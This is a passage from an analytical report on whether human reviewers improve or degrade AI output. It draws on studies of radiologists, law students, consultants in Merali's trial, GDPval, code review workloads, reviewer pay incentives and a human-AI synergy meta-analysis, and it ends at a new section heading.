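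The list of five diagnoses seems to have been a bad format. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis that came with reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes people less likely to think of a sixth.

The researchers also conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists to catch errors, but this is doubtful. Radiologists who saw little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning were not noticeably better at rejecting them. The reasoning may have made them readier to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), which gave that group better advice to follow. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every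 format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists.

### Training and warnings

Physicians who have been taught about AI errors can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done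 worse.

Like general distrust, a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not identify which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a more specific warning. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

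The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, but only the traffic light could help a physician tell good recommendations from bad ones. The traffic light should work less well on ChatGPT's real errors than on planted ones, because other language models are more likely to share the real ones.

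## Exams and office tasks: people given AI who score below the AI alone

Law students and office workers have also done worse with AI than the AI did alone. Exams make this comparison easy, since a professor can mark a model's answers together with the students'. But the AI-alone score depends on the prompt. In the best-known exam experiment, the AI scored higher than the students with some prompts and lower with others.

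### GPT-4 and the Minnesota law students

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, compared how 48 University of Minnesota students did on law exams with and without GPT-4. According to a Reuters report reprinted by Practice Source, the students came from two courses, one introducing American law and legal reasoning and the other on insurance law. They took the final exam without AI and then a different final with GPT-4. Before the second exam, they had some training in writing prompts (Legal Cheek, *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, 2023).

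With GPT-4, multiple-choice scores rose by an average of 29 percentage points, and by 45 points among the weaker students. Essay scores did not improve. The strongest students scored about 20 points lower with GPT-4 than without it. Schwarcz told Reuters that the AI may have made them lazier, or less inclined to reason for themselves once it had framed the issue.

The essays give some support to this. *How AI is Reshaping Legal Skills Development and Practice*, a summary by the Australian legal training centre Leo Cussen, reports that the AI-assisted essays were clearer and more accurate, but were less well organised, overlooked issues and engaged less with particular cases. Overlooking issues loses marks in a law exam, because students earn many of their marks by spotting the legal problems in a set of facts.

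Still, the fall among strong students is uncertain. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) later described the experiment's effect on top students as nil or slightly negative, and noted that the original study had acknowledged limitations in how it measured the effect of starting skill.

One likely problem is regression to the mean. Exam scores depend partly on luck, so students who score highest on one exam tend to do worse on the next, and those who score lowest tend to do better, with or without AI. If scores on two exams correlate at 0.6 and have the same spread, students who beat the class average by 20 points on the first will beat it by 12 on average on the second. If Choi and Schwarcz identified the strong students by their scores on the exam without AI, some of the 20-point drop would have happened anyway.

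The researchers also had GPT-4 take the exams alone, using four kinds of prompt. The simplest contained only the question. The others also asked the model to reason step by step, showed it sample answers, or gave it lecture notes and other course material. Leo Cussen reports that the course material worked best. GPT-4 performed at the level of a mediocre student with basic prompts, but with the best prompts it outscored both the average student working alone and the average student using GPT-4.

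However, the students prompted GPT-4 themselves, then reviewed and edited what it gave them, rather than starting from the well-prompted answer, so part of the gap comes from their weaker prompts. A student could have pasted in the question, received a mediocre answer, improved it, and still scored below the well-prompted model. Choi and Schwarcz take their result as a hint that removing people altogether may become worthwhile for some tasks, but it is at least as good an argument for giving people a better prompt.

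A newer trial at the same law school reversed the roles by having about 100 upper-level students write a legal memo without AI and then revise it with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Weaker memos often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse. The students had only 20 minutes for the revision and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a blog post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. Regression to the mean may have contributed here as well, since a memo graded generously the first time will tend to get a lower grade the second time. But as in the 2023 experiment, using AI seems to have moved people towards a middle level, helping weaker students and hurting stronger ones.

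### AI alone on law exams since 2023

Models have since become much better at law exams. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues found that the original ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four Minnesota exams. Professors at the University of Maryland later tested several models on their own finals and graded them on the same curve as their students. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports the earlier results, and TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports the latest.

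| Model | Exams | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Minnesota, results published January 2023 | C+ on average |
| GPT-4-turbo | Maryland, three semesters before spring 2025 | between B+ and D |
| o3 | Maryland, spring 2025 | three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B |
| GPT-5.5 | Maryland, spring 2026 | two A+, five others in the A range, one B+ |

The Maryland professors wonder whether progress has stalled, since GPT-5.5 did no better than o3 despite being newer and having more time to reason. They accept that this could be noise, with so few exams. The grading scale may also hide improvement, because A+ is the highest grade and a model that already gets several has little room to score higher.

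o3's worst grade was in administrative law. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent on how far courts should defer to government agencies, after the model's training data ended. A student who had attended the course would have known this and could have corrected the answer, so this is a good legal equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. In most of the other courses, a typical student would have been reviewing an answer better than their own.

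Careful prompting may also matter less than it did in 2023. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that a model answered every question correctly on an official Law School Admission Test (LSAT). It also reports that changing the prompt made no meaningful difference for eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lecture notes might still help on a law school exam, though, because it also tests what a particular professor taught, while an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it.

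### Newer experiments with students and documents

The Maryland exercises had no group of students working with AI, so they can't show whether people with AI still score below a well-prompted model. The newer exam experiments mostly compare people with AI to people without it. In *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, 112 graduate students at Georgia Tech took two midterms in time series analysis and could use AI tools on one of them. The researchers coded screen recordings for what each student looked at and how they prompted the AI. Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students were well prepared to use it, and students who used it more often or for longer did not do better.

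The exam software blocked copying and pasting to discourage students from submitting AI answers without thinking. Students therefore had to retype or reword each question before a chatbot could answer it. This probably prevented some students from getting good answers, though it may also have stopped others from accepting the chatbot's mistakes.

In a recent experiment that did score the AI alone, people with a chatbot answered more accurately than the chatbot alone, the opposite of the Minnesota result. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Each person had the manual as a PDF and a chatbot that could search it. The chatbot used one of three Llama models, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the result held for all three.

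The people did better than the chatbot alone, but the set-up favoured them. For each query, the chatbot retrieved five passages from almost 2,500 and answered from those. When it worked alone, it received each question once, in the original wording. A person who got a poor answer could rephrase the question or check the PDF. The experiment also had no group working from the PDF alone, so some of the participants' success may not have come from the chatbot.

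### Merali's trial of 13 models

Outside medicine, Merali's trial is the strongest evidence that people using a good model can score below the model alone. Merali scored people alone, people with AI and AI alone on the same tasks, using models that ranged from weak to very strong. Merali preregistered the trial, publicly recording the plan in advance.

More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They had to earn over $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience in their field and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Merali randomly assigned them to do a task from their own profession either without AI or with one of 13 language models in a chat window. Experts with more than five years' experience graded the results from 0 to 7.

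Five of the nine tasks were analytical, meaning participants could do them by reading, thinking and writing. For example, a data analyst had to compare four versions of an online grocer's checkout page and recommend one. A consultant had to plan a skincare company's response after an influencer's video about skin irritation went viral. The other four tasks required outside tools, such as a spreadsheet, or work with long PDF reports. The comparison with AI alone covers only the analytical tasks.

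On those tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. AI alone gained 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the best models averaged more than 6.0. But people with AI averaged about 4.35 whether they had a stronger or a weaker model.

| | AI alone | People with that AI | Difference from the better of AI alone and people alone |
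|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

The trial therefore found synergy with the weaker models and negative synergy with the strongest ones. An employer who had tested only a weak model would have had good reason to keep people involved, but doing so after upgrading to one of the strongest models could have lowered scores by more than a point.

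The overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's score. Merali graded 109 AI-alone answers from 11 models, about ten per model, so the highest averages may be partly due to luck. The gain of 0.51 points per tenfold increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even so, a simple test suggests that a difference this large between the AI's improvement and the people's would arise by chance less than one time in 50. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the grades as independent when answers from the same model probably resemble one another.

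### How much time the AI saved

Merali's main result on speed is that each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%. Some of that reduction comes from having any AI at all, because the calculation includes people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a time saving of about 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

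The average time participants took fell by less than two and a half minutes with AI, from around 26, and that difference could also be due to chance. Yet the trial reports that AI raised their base pay per minute by 81%. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission, so this figure depends entirely on how long they took.

Both figures can be right because a few fast workers can greatly raise average pay per minute. If two people each take 25 minutes, they earn an average of $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is the same, but their average pay rises to $1.67 a minute. AI seems to have helped some people finish very quickly while saving the typical participant much less time. The 81% increase is also measured from a statistical baseline of $0.69 a minute. Compared with the $0.98 that people without AI actually averaged, the increase was about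 57%.

### Did people stop at "good enough"?

Merali proposes in the introduction that the grades are flat because people work to a fixed standard and go no further, but argues in the results section that people make strong drafts worse, bringing them down towards the level of their own work.

Averaging is the simplest version of the second idea. If everyone submitted work halfway between the AI's draft and what they would have written alone, their grades would still rise with better models, by about 0.26 points per tenfold increase in compute. Merali estimates a change of −0.03 points for people with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.27. This is evidence against equal averaging but does not quite rule it out, because 0.26 is just inside the interval.

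The weaker models are a bigger problem for this explanation. With them, averaging predicts a grade of about 3.5, but the actual grade was about 4.3, so people evidently did something more useful than averaging two mediocre answers. With the strongest models, averaging predicts grades between 4.3 and 4.8, close to what people got.

The results with weak models are easy to explain if people stop working once a draft is good enough, since they may have kept improving the model's draft until it met their standard. This explains the results with strong models less well. Someone who would be content with a 4 and receives a draft worth 6 can submit it unchanged and get a 6, so a participant who cared only about finishing early should have done extremely well with the best models.

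For grades to stay near 4.35, many participants must either have failed to get a draft that good or have got one and made it worse. The first is quite plausible if people also stop asking the AI for more once they have something acceptable. A participant might request an outline, or help with one paragraph, and write the rest. The analytical tasks came with written briefs that could be pasted into the chat, so a participant who wanted a full draft could probably have got one without difficulty.

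The pay scheme gave people some reason to stop improving their answers once they reached a grade of 5. That grade doubled their payment from $15 to $30, and a 6 or 7 earned nothing extra. But their average grade was 4.35, and many of them missed the bonus. With the best models, submitting the AI's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus, and in less time.

Participants could not know this because nobody told them what grade a draft would receive. A person whose own work averages 3.5 may not be able to tell a 5 from a 6, and may believe that their rewrite is better. Failing to recognise good work would produce low grades even among people trying hard for the bonus.

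If people stop working once they reach a fixed standard, better models should let them reach it sooner. The trial found little evidence of this on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute saved an estimated 1% to 5% of the time, depending on the statistical controls, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

Evidence from legal work fits the "good enough" explanation better. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned 60 law students to do four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4. AI changed quality by between −0.07 and +0.24 on a four-point grading scale, and cut the time students took by between 12% and 32%. The students seem to have used the AI mainly to finish sooner.

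But AI sometimes does improve the quality of law students' work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and a legal research assistant called Vincent AI. Students produced better work with AI on four of six tasks, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). Their higher grades are evidence that law students don't work to a fixed standard regardless of the tools they use.

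Another way to test the idea is to prompt people to think harder about their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) covers 594 essays that people wrote with AI, some of them with prompts to reflect on their own thinking. These prompts raised the quality of people's first essays by 0.09 points, from a baseline of about 2.75. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it was the same size after the researchers adjusted for time spent. A language model graded the essays and spread its scores less widely than human graders did, so the real gain may be somewhat larger. People apparently had some room to improve, but the experiment gives no reason to think that reflection alone would close a gap of a point or more on Merali's scale.

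### What people did with the AI

Merali's claim that participants "actively degrade" the output of the best models is an inference from group averages. The website monitored how people used the AI, but the paper doesn't report their prompts or edits. It also doesn't show that anyone in the trial received the draft that scored 6.0 when the model worked alone.

The chat records could help explain much of why participants scored below the AI alone. Graders could score the best draft each participant received and compare it with what the participant submitted. If the draft scored 6 and the submission scored 4, rewriting lowered the score. If the drafts also scored about 4, the participants had asked the AI for too little. The researchers who studied g-AMIE, the medical interviewing system, made this kind of before-and-after comparison.

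Some participants may also have reworded good drafts because they worried that pasted text would look like the work of a bot. Submissions graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali says these typically showed a failure to follow instructions or "evidence of bot usage". Merali does not say whether participants knew this.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed what 20 professionals asked, copied and checked as they worked with a coding agent, and kept full logs. The participants included designers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data had no record of who had left, and participants were told this in the written instructions.

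When the agent was given the whole task in one prompt, it typically made a serious mistake. It used some of the columns in the data to invent a label for employees who were likely to leave, then used the same columns to predict that label. This is like defining a tall person as anyone over 180 centimetres and then predicting who is tall from their height. The resulting accuracy, often above 90%, doesn't measure how well the method predicts who will really leave. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error.

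People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task, but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less. If something similar happened in Merali's trial, some participants may have lost marks by working harder rather than by stopping at "good enough", because they insisted on doing and understanding the analysis themselves when the model's first answer was already good. The same habit would protect them on a task where the model's first answer is badly wrong.

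Ma and colleagues studied only 20 people and rightly present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They also found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. This matters for Merali's trial, where participants rated their own use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5, because such ratings are a poor substitute for records of what they did.

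### Limits of Merali's trial

The results come from a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet repeated the trial with the same design. The tasks took between 20 minutes and an hour, whereas a consulting project may last weeks and depend on what the client said in earlier meetings. A person who knows that history may have much more to add than someone reading a one-page brief.

Most of the participants were also online recruits, who earned nothing extra for a grade above 5. A manager whose own client will read the memo has a stronger reason to aim higher, and more chance to learn over several months what a particular model does well. But a busy manager may give the draft less attention than a participant who could double their pay.

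The trial was inconclusive on tasks that needed tools. Grades on these tasks were 0.27 points higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, and the models could not operate the spreadsheets or other software themselves. Agents that can might produce quite different results.

In the task from this group that most resembled ordinary review, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether to open a textile factory in Greece. The brief suggested that the analyst had relied on AI, and several figures did not seem to match the source documents. Merali does not report a separate result for this task or an AI-alone score for comparison.

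## What review costs in time and money

A reviewer can make an AI's answers more accurate and still cost more than the improvement is worth. The formula for fixes and breaks gives the gain in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. Review pays only if

gain in accuracy × extra value of a right answer > reviewer's time × hourly cost

### When a better answer is worth the time

The reviewer in the earlier table fixed half of the AI's errors and made one right answer in twenty wrong, which raised the accuracy of a 90% system by half a percentage point. Suppose a right answer is worth $2,000 more than a wrong one, and the reviewer costs $200 an hour and spends six minutes on each case. Review then adds an average of $10 in value per case but costs $20.

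With $4,000 at stake the review breaks even, and with $50,000 at stake it brings $250 of benefit for the same $20. This is the usual reason for reviewing important decisions. But higher stakes also magnify any harm the reviewer does, as the same reviewer's results with three systems show:

| AI alone | Change in accuracy from review | Net value per case, $2,000 at stake | Net value per case, $50,000 at stake |
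|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +11.5 points | +$210 | +$5,730 |
| 90% | +0.5 points | −$10 | +$230 |
| 98% | −3.9 points | −$98 | −$1,970 |

Raising the stakes makes reviewing the 98% system less worthwhile. A bank or hospital can't justify a reviewer only by how serious a mistake would be. It also needs evidence that the reviewer improves the answers, or at least removes worse errors than they add.

A reviewer's hourly rate doesn't account for delay. An answer that takes six minutes to check may wait two days for a reviewer to become available, and a customer may care much more about the wait.

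### GDPval: from 90 times faster to 1.12 times

Checking can use up most of the time a fast model saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark OpenAI built from the real work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On its 220 public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to complete each one, worth $361 at typical wages. Experts who assessed the models' work took 109 minutes, worth $86.

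Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time for a task if an expert tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. They counted the model's work as good enough when graders preferred it to a human expert's, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, checking took 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand took 404 minutes. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working without AI.

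| Model | Share of work preferred to the expert's | Speed advantage, unchecked | After one attempt and a check | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Review also shrinks GPT-5's price advantage, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times if the expert tries the model once and 1.63 times if the expert tries it repeatedly. An expert who used GPT-4o would have finished later than one who ignored it, because checking its work took nearly two hours and the expert usually had to do the task anyway.

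Redoing the work takes about 246 of the 360 minutes with GPT-5, so newer models should save far more time. But if an expert still spent 109 minutes checking work that never needed redoing, the whole process would be only about 3.6 times faster than working without AI. A better or faster model would then hardly help unless checking also got quicker.

These estimates come from a formula, since nobody timed experts working this way. The formula probably overstates how much work repairs take. When GPT-5's work lost, graders most often described it as acceptable but weaker than the human's, and an expert would often touch up such work instead of starting again. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking one another's work. On the other hand, it assumes that the expert can always tell whether the model's work is good enough, although human graders agreed with one another only 71%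 of the time.

### Legal drafts and clinical notes

Lawyers and doctors have saved time with AI in some trials, but less than the models' speed would suggest. In Choi and colleagues' trial with law students, GPT-4 hardly changed the quality of the work but saved an average of 39 minutes on a court complaint, 22 on a contract, 8 on a section of an employee handbook and 29 on a client memo. The students had good reason to hurry, because they were told to imagine a client who was sensitive to fees and to stop once they would feel comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer.

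The trial measured the students' time, including their own checking, but not their supervisors' time. It therefore shows a saving for the junior lawyer but not necessarily for the firm. If the supervisor costs twice as much per hour and needs an extra 15 minutes to check a memo written with AI, the 29-minute saving disappears.

Clinical notes are short, so a doctor may take nearly as long to check one as to write it. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians in a Kyoto eye department wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts took 59 seconds less per summary than those who wrote from scratch, but 53 seconds more per referral, and both differences could be due to chance.

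Editing did improve the documents. On a ten-point scale, edited summaries scored 7.8, compared with 6.9 for summaries that physicians wrote themselves and 6.0 for unedited drafts. For referrals, the scores were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3, in the same order. The system might therefore suit a hospital that wants better documents more than one that wants to save time. The developers chose a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for its speed, so its drafts left physicians plenty to improve. Only one expert graded each case, which makes the scores less certain.

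The time saving was clearer for orthopaedic surgeons' notes. According to *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians took 55 seconds to edit an AI draft and 81 seconds to write a note themselves. Editing drafts would therefore save about 17 minutes over a day with 40 new patients.

When drafts are poor, even slow editing can be worth the money. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At $200 an hour, editing would cost $15 per note. If both figures applied to the same system, editing would pay for itself as long as a note with such an error cost at least $27 more than one without. Few real systems have both figures, because researchers rarely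 measure how much work editing takes.

Drawing on tests of AI on financial documents, Ahuja (2026) concludes in *The Checking Problem* that an organisation can check everything when checking takes much less work than producing the answer, as when a tool copies a fee from a contract, but not when checking takes nearly as much thought as deciding. Ahuja estimates that a reviewer has to inspect all the output from a tool that doesn't state its confidence in its answers, but only 49% from one that states its confidence and cites its sources. That estimate allows errors in 1% of the output, a limit that three of the 20 set-ups Ahuja tested exceeded.

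### When output grows faster than reviewing hours

An organisation can increase AI output in days, but hiring and training reviewers takes much longer. Software companies were among the first to face this problem. Programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

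| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in output, reviewers were commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they were not doing less work. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed would have grown roughly ninefold.

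He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. The company kept up mainly by sending more work through without human review.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. The human reviews it gave up may have been catching few errors, or the automated reviews may have caught the same errors. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that many defects never lead to a reversal and that reversals are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

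Less thorough review may not show up in the cost per item either. The median pull request at this company grew from 35 lines to 61. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each one, the review costs $20 at either size, but the time per line falls from about ten seconds to six. If that lowers the fix rate from 50% to 30% while the break rate stays at 5%, review goes from raising a 90% accurate system's accuracy by half a point to lowering it by 1.5 points.

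Hurried reviewers may also change fewer right answers to wrong ones, because they change less overall. In the extreme case they approve everything, and the organisation pays $20 for a review that leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged.

*Level Up!* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft. Keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, according to 56% of them, while 22% said it had become easier. In the same survey, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said this happened less often. One developer complained that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review."

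Most respondents who reviewed with AI thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they were no less likely than other respondents to struggle with the volume. This doesn't show that the tools fail to help, because people may turn to them when they are already overloaded. Only about 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

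*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that code output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say.

### The rising price of attention

Even a reviewer with enough time needs a reason to look closely at answers that are nearly always right. In research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping reviewers vigilant requires higher pay as the AI improves.

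Suppose an employer pays a reviewer for every answer that turns out right. Checking an answer carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $5, and it fixes half of the AI's errors without adding new ones. If the AI is 90% accurate, careful checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid from 90% to 95%. That increase is worth $5 to the reviewer only if the payment is at least $100 per right answer. If the AI is 98% accurate, checking raises the chance by only one percentage point, so the payment has to be at least $500. The employer pays this for nearly every answer, including those the AI had already got right.

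*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that accuracy-based payment schemes have this problem in general. It proposes basing pay on planted test items instead, which can keep reviewers working at a limited cost however accurate the AI becomes. The $500 figure shows how badly one payment scheme can fail, but it is not a forecast of reviewers' wages, because many professionals also check carefully out of pride or habit.

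*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and that even a motivated reviewer can check only so many items. Checking a very accurate system can therefore cost more per error found, because there are fewer errors to find and people miss a larger share of them.

### Will competition remove the reviewer?

Some economists expect competition to push reviewers out even where they improve results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying that work falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time. Eventually, using unverified AI becomes "privately rational" for a firm, although society bears part of the risk.

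Suppose review costs a firm $20 per case and prevents an average of $50 in losses, of which $10 would fall on the firm and $40 on other people. If the firm drops review, it gains $10 per case but other people lose $40, for a net loss of $30. A rival that drops review can charge less and deliver sooner. Unless customers can see the difference in quality, a more careful firm may have to drop review too or lose business.

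The argument assumes that checking will stay expensive. Software tests already catch many errors without human review, and Ahuja's results suggest that better-designed output can reduce how much people have to inspect. Customers who buy the same service repeatedly may also notice poor work and leave.

Organizations differ on whether to keep human review. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM forbids human review of its agents' code, while the Debian project requires human review of every change. Kahn (2025) reports in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI* that at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, AI drafts memos and junior lawyers check them. These examples show that some firms will drop human review, but they don't show that the reviewers they dropped had been improving accuracy.

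Catalini and colleagues' main proposed solution is to make firms liable for the harm they cause. In the example, a firm that had to cover the other $40 would lose $30 per case by dropping the reviewer.

Rare, very large losses can also justify a review that seems wasteful day to day. Suppose one case in 10,000 leads to a loss of $1 million, and a reviewer would prevent half of these losses. The review is worth an average of $50 per case but costs only $20. Yet a firm that drops it has about a 90% chance of getting through its next 1,000 cases without such a loss, having saved $20,000, and its managers could then easily conclude that they were right to drop it.

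GDPval's cost estimates leave out catastrophic failures. Graders judged that about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost to a human expert's would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is less than 2% of all GPT-5's work. If an $86 review of each task caught all of these failures, the reviews would pay for themselves on that basis alone as long as the average failure cost about $5,000 or more.

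Liability is a weaker deterrent for a small firm, which may go bankrupt before it can pay for a $1 million mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can absorb or insure such losses to gain an advantage as AI takes over more of the work. An insurer that covers the mistakes would also have a reason to check whether reviewers catch any.

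## When a person still adds accuracy

Reviewers sometimes improve an AI's answers. In the experiments so far, the best predictor of improvement is whether the reviewer was better than the AI at the task to begin with.

### Relative skill

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments used different scales, so they converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

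| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | Difference on such a test |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 6.4 points higher |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | 2.3 points lower |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 4.6 points higher |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | 5.4 points lower |

If people simply chose answers between their own and the AI's, they would score below the better of the two in both of the last rows. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

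Their examples of hotel reviews and bird photographs fit this explanation. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both tasks left room for improvement. To reach their actual score of 69% on the reviews, people would have had to side with the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, while always following the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. To reach 90% on the birds, they would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of disagreements, compared with only 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

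The experiments appeared between January 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved language models like today's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because luck partly determines whether people or the AI score higher in an experiment, and the better of the two scores therefore tends to be a little too high. This exaggerates the pairs' losses but makes their gains in experiments where people outperformed the AI more convincing.

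The type of task mattered too. People with AI lost accuracy when they chose among fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though only 34 results concerned creation and the gain could be due to chance. The consultants and managers in Merali's trial were also doing creative work, but they scored well below the strongest models. So being better than the AI probably matters more than doing creative work.

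### Learning from results

Reviewers may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

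Pairs that received this feedback scored slightly above the better partner (g = +0.12), while those without it scored slightly below (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

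This makes sense if people have to learn which explanations go with right answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never finds out that it was wrong.

However, none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants, although the pattern stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the characteristics in the original meta-analysis. In three experiments with detailed enough data, people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. That reduces the loss but can at best bring people up to the AI's score, and to score higher they also have to learn where the AI fails.

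Feedback does not always correct people, as the experiment with false patient labels showed. Hiring managers get even less feedback, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

### Evidence the AI does not have

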